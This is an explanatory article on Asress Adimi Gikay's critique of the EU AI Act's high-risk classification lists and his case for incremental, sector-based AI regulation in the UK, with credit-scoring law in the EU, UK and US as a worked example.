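# Asress Adimi Gikay on the EU AI Act and the UK's approach to AI regulation

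## Gikay's work and the two systems of regulation it compares

Asress Adimi Gikay is a legal scholar at Brunel University of London who writes about the regulation of artificial intelligence, data protection and police use of facial recognition. He mainly argues that the European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into risk classes in a way that burdens some too heavily and misses others, and that the United Kingdom should not copy it. He wants the UK to build its rules step by step and sector by sector, around a general legal test of risk, with a central authority and a basis in statute that its present policy lacks. He makes the case most fully in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism* (2024), an article in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology*. Brunel University London's *New study* summarises it for general readers.

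### From credit scoring to AI law in general

In July 2026, Brunel University London's project page *Towards Improved Access to Justice* still listed Gikay as Senior Lecturer in AI, Disruptive Innovation and Law at Brunel Law School. He also sits on the board of the university's AI research centre.

His research began with consumer credit. His 2020 doctoral thesis at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa compared how EU and US law deal with automated credit scoring, in which software estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. He first examined what existing consumer-credit law covered, then what new rules might add, an order he used again in later work. *The American Way* (2021) returned to algorithmic credit scoring, against the background of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR is the EU's main privacy law and has special provisions on automated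 decision-making, meaning decisions that software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement.

Gikay's next subject was data protection. The press articles listed on his Brunel University London staff page, *Dr Asress Gikay*, include one from December 2021 urging European data protection authorities to rethink their approach to consent and facial recognition in schools. Another, from February 2022, reported on 50 well-known websites, most of which he found were collecting visitors' data illegally.

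By the end of 2022 he was writing regularly about the police. In an article that November, he opposed a complete ban on police facial recognition. *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Real-Time Facial Recognition Technology*, published in the *Cambridge Law Journal* in December 2023, proposes an incremental approach to the technology. He wrote about AI regulation as a whole in the same period. *The Conversation* published his short article "How the UK is getting AI regulation right" in June 2023, and his long comparison of the EU and the UK followed a year later. That comparison draws in part on a working paper he wrote with colleagues about flaws in the AI Act's high-risk category.

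Most of the later work that Brunel lists is commentary. In 2025 Gikay wrote for the *EUobserver* about companies that scrape facial images from the internet and about deepfake financial scams on Meta's platforms. That September he published an opinion piece, *Policing facial recognition is here to stay, risks included*. In January 2026 he sent the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, a 24-page *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*. It is his most detailed statement of the law he wants Parliament to pass for the police.

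Gikay has also begun to study the use of AI in courts. He and Eoin Guilfoyle, a criminal lawyer at Brunel, planned two days of mock trials for June 2026 to test whether an AI system that retrieves and presents evidence shortens hearings. Some trials would use the system and others would be traditional. The company that makes the system is paying part of the cost.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds people and companies in every member state directly, without national legislation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. It applies across industries and sets stricter requirements for higher risks, defining risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The interests it protects include health, safety,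 fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

The EU AI Act bans some practices outright. Article 5 gives the full list, which includes certain kinds of psychological manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools unless it serves a medical or safety purpose. In 2026 the EU added AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented.

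Below the prohibitions come high-risk AI systems, which companies may sell and use only if they meet strict duties. A system can enter this class by either of two routes. One is Annex III, a list of uses under eight headings:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
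- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Of Gikay's two applied subjects, consumer credit scoring falls under essential services and police facial recognition falls under biometrics. Lawyers call these systems "stand-alone" because they do not have to be part of a physical product.

The other route to high-risk status depends on harmonisation legislation, the EU's product-safety laws for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and if that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Gikay gives medical software as an example of an AI system that is itself a product.

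Most of the duties fall on the provider, broadly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Deployers, the Act's word for organisations that use a system in their work, have a shorter list, and importers have some duties too. Gikay summarises what a provider must do:

- Run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider estimates the risks of intended use and of foreseeable misuse, removes or reduces them by design as far as is technically feasible, and controls what remains.
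- Govern the data. Training, validation and test sets must suit the system's purpose, and the provider must look for biases in them and correct those it finds.
- Write technical documentation, and design the system to keep records of its operation.
- Give deployers the information they need to use the system properly.
- Make human oversight possible.
- Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
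- Complete a conformity assessment, a check against all these requirements, before the system goes on the market. For most stand-alone systems the provider carries out this check itself.

Article 16 adds some administrative duties for providers of high-risk AI systems. They must have a quality-management system and put their name and address on the system or its packaging (Springlex's online copy of the text, *Article 16 Obligations of providers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024). They must also affix the CE marking (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules), register the system, take corrective action when something is wrong, and prove compliance when a national authority asks (copy from DATUREX GmbH, a German data-protection firm, 2024).

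A lighter set of duties concerns only transparency. Article 50, for instance, requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, and that publishers of deepfakes disclose that the material is artificial. These duties can apply to a high-risk system in addition to the others.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into other companies' products. The models behind ChatGPT are an example. Providers must document these models and give information to the companies that build on them. Providers of the most powerful models, those that present what the Act calls systemic risk, have further obligations. Gikay mostly sets this chapter aside. He thinks it creates no new risk category, because a system built on such a model can still be prohibited, high-risk or low-risk depending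 on its use.

The Act takes effect in stages, and the EU changed the timetable in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the need for changes partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component. The Act no longer directly covers machinery, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports, and the Commission can now add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law instead. Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules*, a notice from the leasing industry's federation, gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and COBALT's *digital omnibus on ai*, a law firm's briefing, confirms that the date for the transparency duties did not change.

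| Part of the Act | Applies from | Original date, if changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | |
| Prohibitions added in 2026 | 2 December 2026 | |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

Gikay's 2024 writing on the high-risk duties concerns the text of the law and its likely effects. No provider has yet had to meet those duties, so there is still no record of enforcement to compare with it.

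### Three risk categories or four

Most accounts of the Act describe four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Examples include the Commission's own presentation of the law and a recent academic paper, *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026). Gikay describes three levels: unacceptable, high and low. His low category includes the systems that have only transparency duties.

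His main reason is that a system on which the Act places no duty is outside the Act, so it makes little sense to treat such systems as one of the Act's categories. Some writers derive a separate "limited-risk" class from Article 95, which encourages providers to apply the high-risk requirements voluntarily through codes of conduct. Gikay replies that encouraging voluntary compliance does not create a new class. He also points out that the Act's provisions do not use the terms "limited", "low" or "minimal" risk, and that neither ordinary language nor law offers a way to tell them apart.

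The reply about Article 95 does not apply to the usual four-part version, in which "limited risk" refers to the transparency duties. The main reason holds up better, though not perfectly. Article 4 of the original Act required all providers and deployers of AI systems, whatever the risk, to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The 2026 amendment weakened this to a duty to take measures in support of such understanding. Under both versions, even a company that uses nothing riskier than a spam filter has a duty under the Act. The number of categories makes little practical difference, since both readings attach the same duties to the same systems. The boundary around the high-risk class is the one that matters to a business and to Gikay's argument.

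### The UK's 2023 white paper

British governments had leaned against a general AI law for years before the white paper. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace this position to the period between 2016 and 2019, when parliamentary committees and the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, favoured further study or narrow rules for particular uses. After the UK left the EU, ministers began to call the policy "pro-innovation". The National AI Strategy of 2021 suggested that existing regulators continue to govern AI at the point of use. It also acknowledged that these regulators might contradict one another or impose overlapping burdens, and it promised a white paper on whether more cross-cutting rules were needed.

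That paper, *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in March 2023. It proposed no new AI regulator and no list of high-risk systems. Each existing regulator would deal with AI in its own field under the law it already applied: the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data, for example, or the Financial Conduct Authority for lending. All of them would work from the same five principles:

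- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely, and the organisations responsible should keep managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its results, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair outcomes in markets.
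- Accountability and governance: someone identifiable should answer for a system at each stage of its life.
- Contestability and redress: people should have a way to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

The principles had no statutory force at first. The government feared that new legal duties would hold back innovation, so it asked regulators to apply the principles within their existing powers. It expected to introduce a legal duty to have due regard to the principles when parliamentary time allowed. Meanwhile, central government would take on the work that no single regulator could do. It would monitor how the framework was working, assess risks that cross sectors, look out for new risks and help regulators interpret the principles consistently. Gikay calls this combination of separate regulators, shared principles and central oversight "coordinate sectoralism".

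The statutory duty did not follow quickly. A bill before Parliament when Gikay was writing in 2024 would have given the arrangement a legal basis and created an AI Authority, but it made no significant progress. Niestadt (2025) reported in *EU and UK approaches to AI*, a March briefing for the European Parliament, that the UK still had no general AI law. By then, the Labour government elected in 2024 had said it would regulate the most powerful AI models, a narrower project than putting the five principles into statute.

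### Why Gikay compares the two

The EU and the UK both want to limit the harms of AI without losing its benefits, and they started from largely the same body of law. The UK has kept its versions of several of the product-safety laws on which part of the AI Act rests, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices, so the EU's method would be easy to borrow. British companies cannot ignore the Act while Parliament decides what to do, because it applies to providers outside the EU that supply AI systems there, and to systems run elsewhere whose output is used in the EU. A London company that sells CV-screening software to a French employer will have to meet the high-risk duties for employment once they apply, whatever British law requires. The same is true if the company runs the software in London and sends only the rankings to Paris. Many firms could face two sets of rules. Gikay asks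 whether the EU's rules are a good model for the UK, and whether a different British system would leave the country's technology companies at a disadvantage.

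## Why Gikay thinks the EU AI Act sorts risks badly

Gikay's main complaint concerns the way the AI Act decides which systems are high-risk. He calls the method compartmentalised risk classification. A system that fits neither of the Act's two lists is not high-risk, however much harm it could do. His 2024 article argues from three premises to a conclusion:

1. High-risk status depends on closed lists: the uses in Annex III and the product-safety laws in Annex I.
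2. Closed lists miss some dangerous uses and catch some harmless ones.
3. The Act's own means of correcting the lists are too slow or too narrow.
4. The UK should therefore not copy the method.

Gikay and several colleagues had already criticised the category in their working paper, *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. He also wrote an EUobserver article, "Where EU efforts to regulate AI fall short", in September 2024.

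The first premise is correct. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call the list of product laws exhaustive, and Annex III is also a closed list. Gikay grants that the lists sometimes allow for context, as when Annex III leaves out biometric systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. He thinks the legislators should have considered context throughout. Ebers's *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly criticises the Act for over-regulating some areas, under-regulating others and not classifying risks case by case.

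### Dangerous uses that the lists miss

Migration forecasting is Gikay's first example. The software uses data on conflicts, displacement and natural disasters to predict movements of people. A government can use the forecast to prepare services for new arrivals, or to stop them at sea. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered tools that assess the risk posed by a particular person entering or wanting to enter the EU, so it left out forecasts about a region. Data protection law may not cover these forecasts either, because the data need not be personal. In 2023 the European Parliament's draft amendments added migration forecasting to the list of covered tools, but the final Act returned to the Commission's narrower wording.

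Gikay is right that these tools fall outside the high-risk class. But the Brunel University London summary quotes him as saying that AI systems used in migration and border management are not high-risk, which is an overstatement because Annex III has a separate heading for them.

The example is weaker as evidence about lists, because Gikay presents it as an unanticipated use when Parliament had anticipated it and proposed a remedy that was not adopted. A general test would have allowed a regulator or court to treat the software as high-risk anyway. Whether that would be better depends on who should decide. Some campaigners see a different problem. Rodelli, quoted in Computer Weekly, objects that the Act gives police and migration authorities a separate and weaker set of rules.

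The second example is software that banks use to detect money laundering. Gikay fears that it could single out customers by race, religion, origin or social background. The nearest entry in Annex III covers profiling by the police, or on their behalf, in criminal investigations. He concludes that this entry does not apply, because a bank that screens transactions is meeting its own legal duty to report suspicious ones.

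The Act's preamble supports that reading. Under Recital 59, even the public units that analyse reports under anti-money-laundering law are not using law-enforcement AI in that administrative work. The legislators seem to have made a choice here too. The gap in protection is also smaller than for migration forecasts, because the GDPR applies to banks' processing of personal data.

Gikay extends the point to tools that audit a company's expenses. He cites the Post Office scandal, in which more than 700 UK branch managers faced criminal prosecution, as an example of the harm faulty accounting software can cause. But the Post Office's system was conventional software, so the scandal is weak evidence about how AI should be classified.

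He also warned that people harmed by an unlisted system would be worse off in court. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have given claimants better access to evidence and made causation easier to prove, mainly where the system was high-risk. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) describes this period as a deregulatory shift. The unequal treatment Gikay predicted therefore never arose, but victims of high-risk systems also lost the promised help.

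### The delivery robot

Gikay illustrates the opposite error with a delivery robot. It follows set routes and meets few surprises in a warehouse, but on a city street it meets cars and pedestrians. He argues that the Act ignores this difference because the robot's class depends on which product law covers it, which in turn depends on seats, wheels and speed.

| Robot | Product law | AI Act duties in 2024 | Since July 2026 |
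|---|---|---|---|
| Has a seat and two or three wheels | Two- and three-wheeler law | Mostly not direct | No change |
| Has a seat and four wheels, exceeds 25 km/h | Motor vehicle law | Mostly not direct | No change |
| Has no seat, or is too slow for the vehicle laws | Machinery law | Direct, if the law requires an outside check | Mostly not direct |

Gikay concludes that if the relevant law requires an outside body to check the robot, its provider faces the Act's strict requirements wherever the robot works. This was wrong from the start for the first two rows, because both vehicle laws are in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from nearly all of the Act, including the provider's duties. The EU is to add AI requirements to the vehicle laws instead. A robot with a seat could formally be classed as high-risk, but its maker would deal mainly with vehicle regulation.

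The third row is the realistic one, since a machine that carries parcels has little need for a seat. Gikay had a stronger case here. Machinery was in Section A in 2024, so the duties would have applied directly, although machinery law requires only some kinds of machine to be checked by an outside body. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B too. Its preamble describes the change as a move to "a sectoral approach", which is close to what Gikay recommends for Britain. The change may bring little relief, because the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

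Part of the example still holds, because the robot's class is the same whether it works indoors or in traffic. But the setting affects the work that follows, since the provider assesses risks in light of the intended use and foreseeable misuse. The maker of a robot sold only for warehouses has fewer dangers to control, but still has to pay for the paperwork.

### The cost and uncertainty figures

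Gikay puts the cost of compliance at €193,000 to €330,000 for one business, including conformity assessments and a quality-management system. The estimate comes from a 2022 paper by CECIMO, the trade association of Europe's machine-tool makers, an industry with an interest in lighter rules. CECIMO published it two years before the Act became law, so it isn't based on what any company has paid to comply. In a footnote, Gikay cites a higher estimate of up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized company, from a 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

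Firms that already have a quality-management system will presumably pay less. The Digital Omnibus also lets smaller companies file simplified documentation, and those with no partner or linked enterprises can use a simpler quality-management system. These changes reduce the burden on the start-ups Gikay worries about, though nobody has yet measured by how much.

The other figure comes from a 2023 study by Gerlach for appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business. It classified more than 100 AI systems used in companies and found the status of 40% unclear. This measures difficulty in applying the draft law, not the share of systems that the law puts in the wrong class. The selection of company systems is also not a sample of the whole market. The result weakens one defence of closed lists, that businesses at least know where they stand, but it gives no reason to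 think that they would know better under a general test.

### Product-safety law as the cause

Gikay traces the method to the Commission's wish not to disturb the EU's harmonisation legislation. These product laws already had their own checks, and companies would have resented a second set. The Commission therefore classed AI in products as high-risk where those laws already required an outside check. Product laws do not cover software that ranks job applicants, for example, so the Commission added a second list for stand-alone systems. In Gikay's account, the Commission ended up applying a method for traditional goods to systems that mainly endanger people's rights.

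This explains Annex I well, since the draft guidelines confirm that the Act builds on the risk classes of the product laws. It explains Annex III less well. The Commission needed something for stand-alone systems because product law had gaps, but it could have written a general test. Gikay does not show that product law ruled one out.

Gikay also overstates how many AI systems the Act treats as high-risk under its rules for regulated products. He treats healthcare software as generally high-risk, on the ground that it is a medical device and needs an outside check. The European Commission stresses that only some regulated products qualify as high-risk.

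The EU has since partly conceded that the high-risk class was too broad. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the old definition of a safety component risked making the class broader than a risk-based approach justified. The amended Act excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's draft guidelines, written before the amendment, use gas appliances to illustrate a similar distinction. Software that makes combustion more efficient counts as a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Software that only schedules the heating does not count if the worst result is a cold house or a high bill. Classification under the closed list of product laws therefore already involves some judgement about consequences.

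Gikay also objects to the product model because several companies may contribute to one AI service, and the larger ones can use contracts to avoid responsibility. The 2026 amendment partly addresses this. If another company turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

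The link with product law also undermines one of Gikay's contrasts with the UK. He writes that the Act creates a single enforcement authority in each member state. Article 70 requires each state to have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that carry out outside checks. A state must name a single point of contact, but it can have several authorities. Article 74 generally leaves regulated products to the authorities that already supervise them, and banks' AI to financial supervisors. Since the amendment, the Commission's AI Office also has sole charge of certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Enforcement in the EU is already partly sectoral, so the two systems differ less than Gikay suggests when he argues that specialist regulators know their fields better.

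### How the EU can correct the lists

Article 7 allows the Commission to change Annex III by delegated act, either adding a use that is at least as risky as those already listed or removing one that no longer poses a significant risk. Gikay sees this power as limited because a new use must fall under one of the eight existing headings, and because Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which either can extend by three more. He also doubts that the Commission will always have the political will to act.

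Gikay's own examples mostly illustrate the last point. Migration forecasting plainly belongs under the migration heading, so the Commission could propose adding it. Software that detects money laundering is a less certain fit, but a customer it flags may lose a bank account, so the Commission could argue that it belongs under essential services. Six months is also fairly quick for a change in the law.

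The 2026 amendment is a better test of whether the EU can adapt. Gikay predicted that a comprehensive law would be hard to change, partly because of the political message a change would send. The EU amended the Act within two years, adding a ban on systems that make intimate images in response to the spread of "nudification" apps.

The direction of the other changes gives Gikay more support. *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, from the University of Exeter, reports on research that describes the rules as a "rigidity trap", difficult to change but not difficult to remove, and the recent amendments as a "partial retreat". The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties and narrowed the product route, but it did not change Article 7 or the list in Annex III. The legislators corrected some of the over-inclusion but none of the omissions that Gikay had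 identified.

The second mechanism is Article 6(3), which exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise cover. A system qualifies if it does one of the following without posing a significant risk:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them
- prepares material for an assessment

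A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider makes the initial judgement, and the Commission can amend the conditions by delegated act.

Gikay finds the exemption too narrow to cure over-inclusion, whereas campaigners worried that it was too broad. Aszódi (2023), in *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, presented a joint statement with 118 organisations against an earlier version. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2024) still warned that the final exceptions would let dangerous systems escape, and Wachter (2024) criticised the Act more widely for relying on self-regulation. These complaints are compatible, since companies that apply a narrow exemption to themselves can still abuse it. As a partial check, a provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendment kept these duties but shortened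 the registration form.

### A general test in place of the lists

Gikay proposes principle-based risk classification instead. The law would treat a use of AI as high-risk if it is "likely to adversely affect public interest", whether or not the system is part of a product. A non-exhaustive list of examples would help people apply the test. Regulators would publish guidance, but a court rather than a supervisory authority would make the final decision in a dispute.

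His model is Article 35 of the GDPR. It requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation considers the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. Three examples always require an assessment:

- extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
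- large-scale processing of sensitive data or criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

National authorities can add to these, and a group of European data protection authorities has published nine criteria for other cases.

Article 35 of the GDPR is only partly suitable as a model. It triggers an assessment, whereas the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to meet a whole set of duties before they can sell them, so a classification mistake has more serious consequences. Article 35 also requires a high risk. Gikay's wording has no such threshold, and read literally, it would make a use high-risk even if the adverse effect were small. If the examples work as they do in Article 35, listed uses would stay high-risk even where they are harmless. The test would then be more useful for adding uses that the lists miss than for removing those that they wrongly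 include.

Self-assessment is another problem. Gikay repeats the criticism that Article 6(3) lets regulated companies judge the risks of their own systems. Under a general test, they would do this for every unlisted system, at least until a regulator or court intervened.

The usual objection to such a test is that it reduces legal certainty. A company needs to know its duties before it designs a product, and a judgment may come years after the sale. Gikay accepts that terms such as "adverse effect" are subjective, but answers that examples, guidance and continuous market monitoring would reduce the uncertainty, and that some uncertainty is unavoidable while the technology is changing.

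The EU's experience weakens the objection, because closed lists have also needed a lot of interpretation. The Commission had to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, as Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. The Commission describes its examples as non-exhaustive and open to updating, much as Gikay recommends. But the examples only interpret the lists and cannot extend them. They are also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

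Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. A company that knows its system is high-risk can therefore still be unsure exactly how to comply.

If the law uses a closed list, a provider whose system is clearly outside it can be sure it has no high-risk duties. A general test can't give that assurance, and Gikay would give it up to cover dangerous uses that nobody has listed. His approach is easier to defend if the threshold is high and regulators answer questions before a product goes on sale. He provides for guidance, but his draft test needs a stricter threshold.

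### The human rights objection

Gikay argues that a looser system need not protect people's rights less well, because a legislature that uses a general test or regulates step by step can still require human rights impact assessments. The legislature would first define high-risk uses and then decide which deployers must carry out an assessment.

He adds that the AI Act's own duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights is narrow. Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services, along with deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Other private companies can use high-risk systems without making this assessment, even if the effects on people's rights are serious.

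The reply shows that his approach is compatible with human rights assessments but leaves open whether Britain would require them, whereas the EU has legislated for them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting on a template for the assessment. Once the duty applies in December 2027, the deployers concerned must complete the assessment before using a system and send the results to the market surveillance authority. Under Gikay's test, a deployer of an unlisted system would first have to recognise that its use was high-risk. If it wrongly decided that the use was not high-risk, it could also skip the rights assessment.

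## Step-by-step regulation and the test case of credit scoring

A general risk test would help British regulators decide which uses of AI need strict rules. Gikay's other main proposal is incrementalism, in which lawmakers change the rules in small steps as evidence of harm appears, instead of passing one comprehensive law.

### Lindblom's argument and the four components

The idea comes from the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, who published "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" in 1959. Lindblom argued that officials cannot work out a comprehensive solution to a complex problem, because human intellectual capacity and the available information are limited, and that they do better to make small changes to existing policy.

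Lindblom wrote about political decisions, and Gikay cites legal scholars who later applied the idea to regulation. Cunningham and Zaring, writing about the 2008 financial crisis, judged incremental adjustment more effective and practical than sweeping reform. Glicksman and Shapiro defended deadline extensions and waivers in environmental law where regulators assess the actual harm. Franco and colleagues found that the EU could regulate nanomaterials by extending its existing laws if it made the necessary amendments.

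Gikay's version has four components:

- Sector-based rules: each industry has its own rules and its own regulator.
- Reliance on existing law: regulators start from the statutes they have, and lawmakers add rules where those fall short.
- Evidence of actual harm: regulators tighten or loosen rules according to what a technology does in use.
- Adaptability: regulators can respond to new risks without waiting for a long parliamentary process.

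Lindblom's argument supports regulating in small steps. But a single AI regulator could also proceed gradually, so Gikay needs separate reasons for dividing the work among sector regulators.

### Coordinated sectoralism and the lesson of US privacy law

One reason is expertise. Gikay quotes the Center for Data Innovation, which told the US Federal Trade Commission that the criteria for judging harm in consumer finance are very different from those in health care. Another reason is that if a single regulator adopts a bad enforcement policy, or starts to serve the companies it supervises, every industry suffers.

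In a June 2023 post on the blog EU Law Analysis, *The UK's pro-innovation AI regulatory framework is a step in the right direction*, Gikay gives the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as his example of such a failure and calls its record on data protection "exceptionally poor". But the example also counts against the UK plan, which leaves the ICO in charge of personal data in every sector. A bank's regulator can't make up for a weak ICO when the problem is how the bank uses its customers' data.

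Gikay does not want Britain to copy the best-known sectoral system, US privacy law. Congress passed separate statutes on driver records, video rentals, children's online data, financial institutions and credit reports, and several agencies enforce them. The system arose partly by accident, as legislators added privacy rules to laws for particular industries without considering the overall result. Gikay also criticises its weak enforcement and heavy reliance on self-regulation. More generally, he accepts that sector regulators can claim authority over the same AI system, treat similar risks differently, or pursue one narrow goal and ignore side effects.

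Gikay expects coordinated sectoralism to prevent this, because the shared principles would bind every regulator and the central authority would watch for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent enforcement. Both measures address fragmentation, which is a separate problem from self-regulation. The 2023 white paper kept much of the self-regulation by initially giving its five principles no statutory force.

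### The 2021 study of credit scoring

Credit scoring is Gikay's most developed example of relying on existing law. Lenders once had loan officers interview applicants, but many now use automated scores, which can draw on unlikely sources such as social networks. In his 2021 article, Gikay discusses the advantages of automated scoring: efficiency, impartiality and financial inclusion (extending credit to people lenders would otherwise turn away). He also examines the risks of inaccuracy and of bias and discrimination.

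He then compares two kinds of law. The GDPR has rules written for automated decisions. It generally prohibits decisions that significantly affect a person if software alone makes them, subject to exceptions, and it requires organisations to disclose information about the process. The US relies mainly on older statutes about finance:

- the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, on the privacy of financial customers
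- the Fair Credit Reporting Act, on the accuracy and use of credit reports
- the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, on discrimination in lending

Other scholars had proposed that the US adopt rules like the GDPR's. Gikay objects that they had shown neither that US credit law was unable to handle the technology nor that the GDPR's rules worked.

Gikay draws part of his case from the Privacy Shield, a 2016 arrangement under which US companies could receive personal data from the EU if they promised to follow EU data protection principles. He recounts that the US Department of Commerce refused to include the rules on automated decisions. The European Commission accepted the refusal because US law already protected consumers from adverse decisions in areas such as credit. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's decision approving the Privacy Shield in July 2020, but it did so over US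 government surveillance, so the judgment doesn't settle whether US law protects credit applicants adequately. The Commission's acceptance is still modest evidence that EU negotiators found US law adequate on paper, but it is little evidence of how rejected applicants fare.

Gikay concludes that consumers have similar protection on both sides of the Atlantic, and that the US needs no special rules for automated credit scoring. He makes an important exception for machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data. He argues that neither legal system is ready for autonomous and unpredictable systems whose decisions nobody can explain. In 2020 he proposed banning machine-learning scores for the loans that matter most to people's lives and allowing them for small ones, which was not an incremental approach. By 2021 he preferred regulation according to risk, along with regulatory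 sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. He called the draft AI Act's risk-based approach a significant improvement. He later objected to the Act's lists, but he still accepts the idea of matching rules to risk.

### How credit-scoring law has changed since

The EU's Court of Justice has since considerably strengthened the GDPR's rules. Its 2023 SCHUFA judgment concerned a loan applicant whom a bank had rejected after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. According to CIPL (2024), a data-policy think tank, SCHUFA refused to say, citing trade secrets and arguing that the bank had made the decision. If that argument had succeeded, an applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either the agency, because it had not made the decision, or the bank, because it did not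 have one.

The Court rejected it. The law firm Hunton reports that producing a score counts as automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court left a German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception. Without one, agencies would need people's express consent before scoring them.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and result of an automated decision. Sargeant (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, says that this largely ended a long debate about whether the GDPR gives such a right. The two judgments weaken Gikay's 2021 claim that the GDPR's detailed rules leave EU consumers no better off. He was judging the GDPR on its first two years, before the Court clarified these points.

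Britain took the opposite approach. In his 2024 article, Gikay used credit scoring to show how the white paper's principles could build on existing law. He argued that British data protection law already gave people a right to an explanation, but that developers did not always do the groundwork, such as documenting how an algorithm works. In his view, a regulator could use the transparency principle to require explainable software and obtain the documentation without Parliament having to overhaul the law.

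A year later, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law he was relying on by replacing the general prohibition in the UK's version of the GDPR. Sargeant explains that lenders may now make solely automated decisions by default, with the strongest limits applying only to decisions that use special category data, such as health or ethnicity. Lenders must still tell people about significant automated decisions, let them object, and provide human review on request. But the Act covers only decisions with no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase it leaves ministers to clarify. Sargeant fears that lenders will add token human checks to escape the rules. The government conceded that the change would probably increase automated decision-making and could lead to discrimination.

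| | Solely automated credit decisions | What a rejected applicant can learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Generally prohibited, with exceptions; the rule can cover the credit agency's score | The logic and result of the decision |
| UK since the 2025 Act | Generally allowed, with safeguards | That the decision was automated, but generally no right to reasons |
| US (federal law) | No general prohibition | The specific main reasons for refusal |

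US law does fairly well in this comparison. Sargeant wants Britain to adopt a similar right to reasons for every refusal of credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. She points out that lenders who must explain their decisions have less scope to discriminate, and that EU consumer-credit law now also includes a right to an explanation. This supports Gikay's view that industry-specific rules can protect people as well as rules about automation can. But existing UK credit law has no equivalent, so someone would still have to write those rules.

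*Navigating the Legal Gray Areas of AI Credit Scoring Across International Borders*, an article in a student law review, objects that the reasons US lenders give may still lack any concrete explanation. It describes the federal government as currently reluctant to regulate private AI development and keen to speed up adoption. Several states, including Colorado, have gone further and now let people opt out of automated processing that has legal or similarly serious effects, according to a commentary on JD Supra. These laws borrow from the GDPR, which Gikay thought unnecessary for credit.

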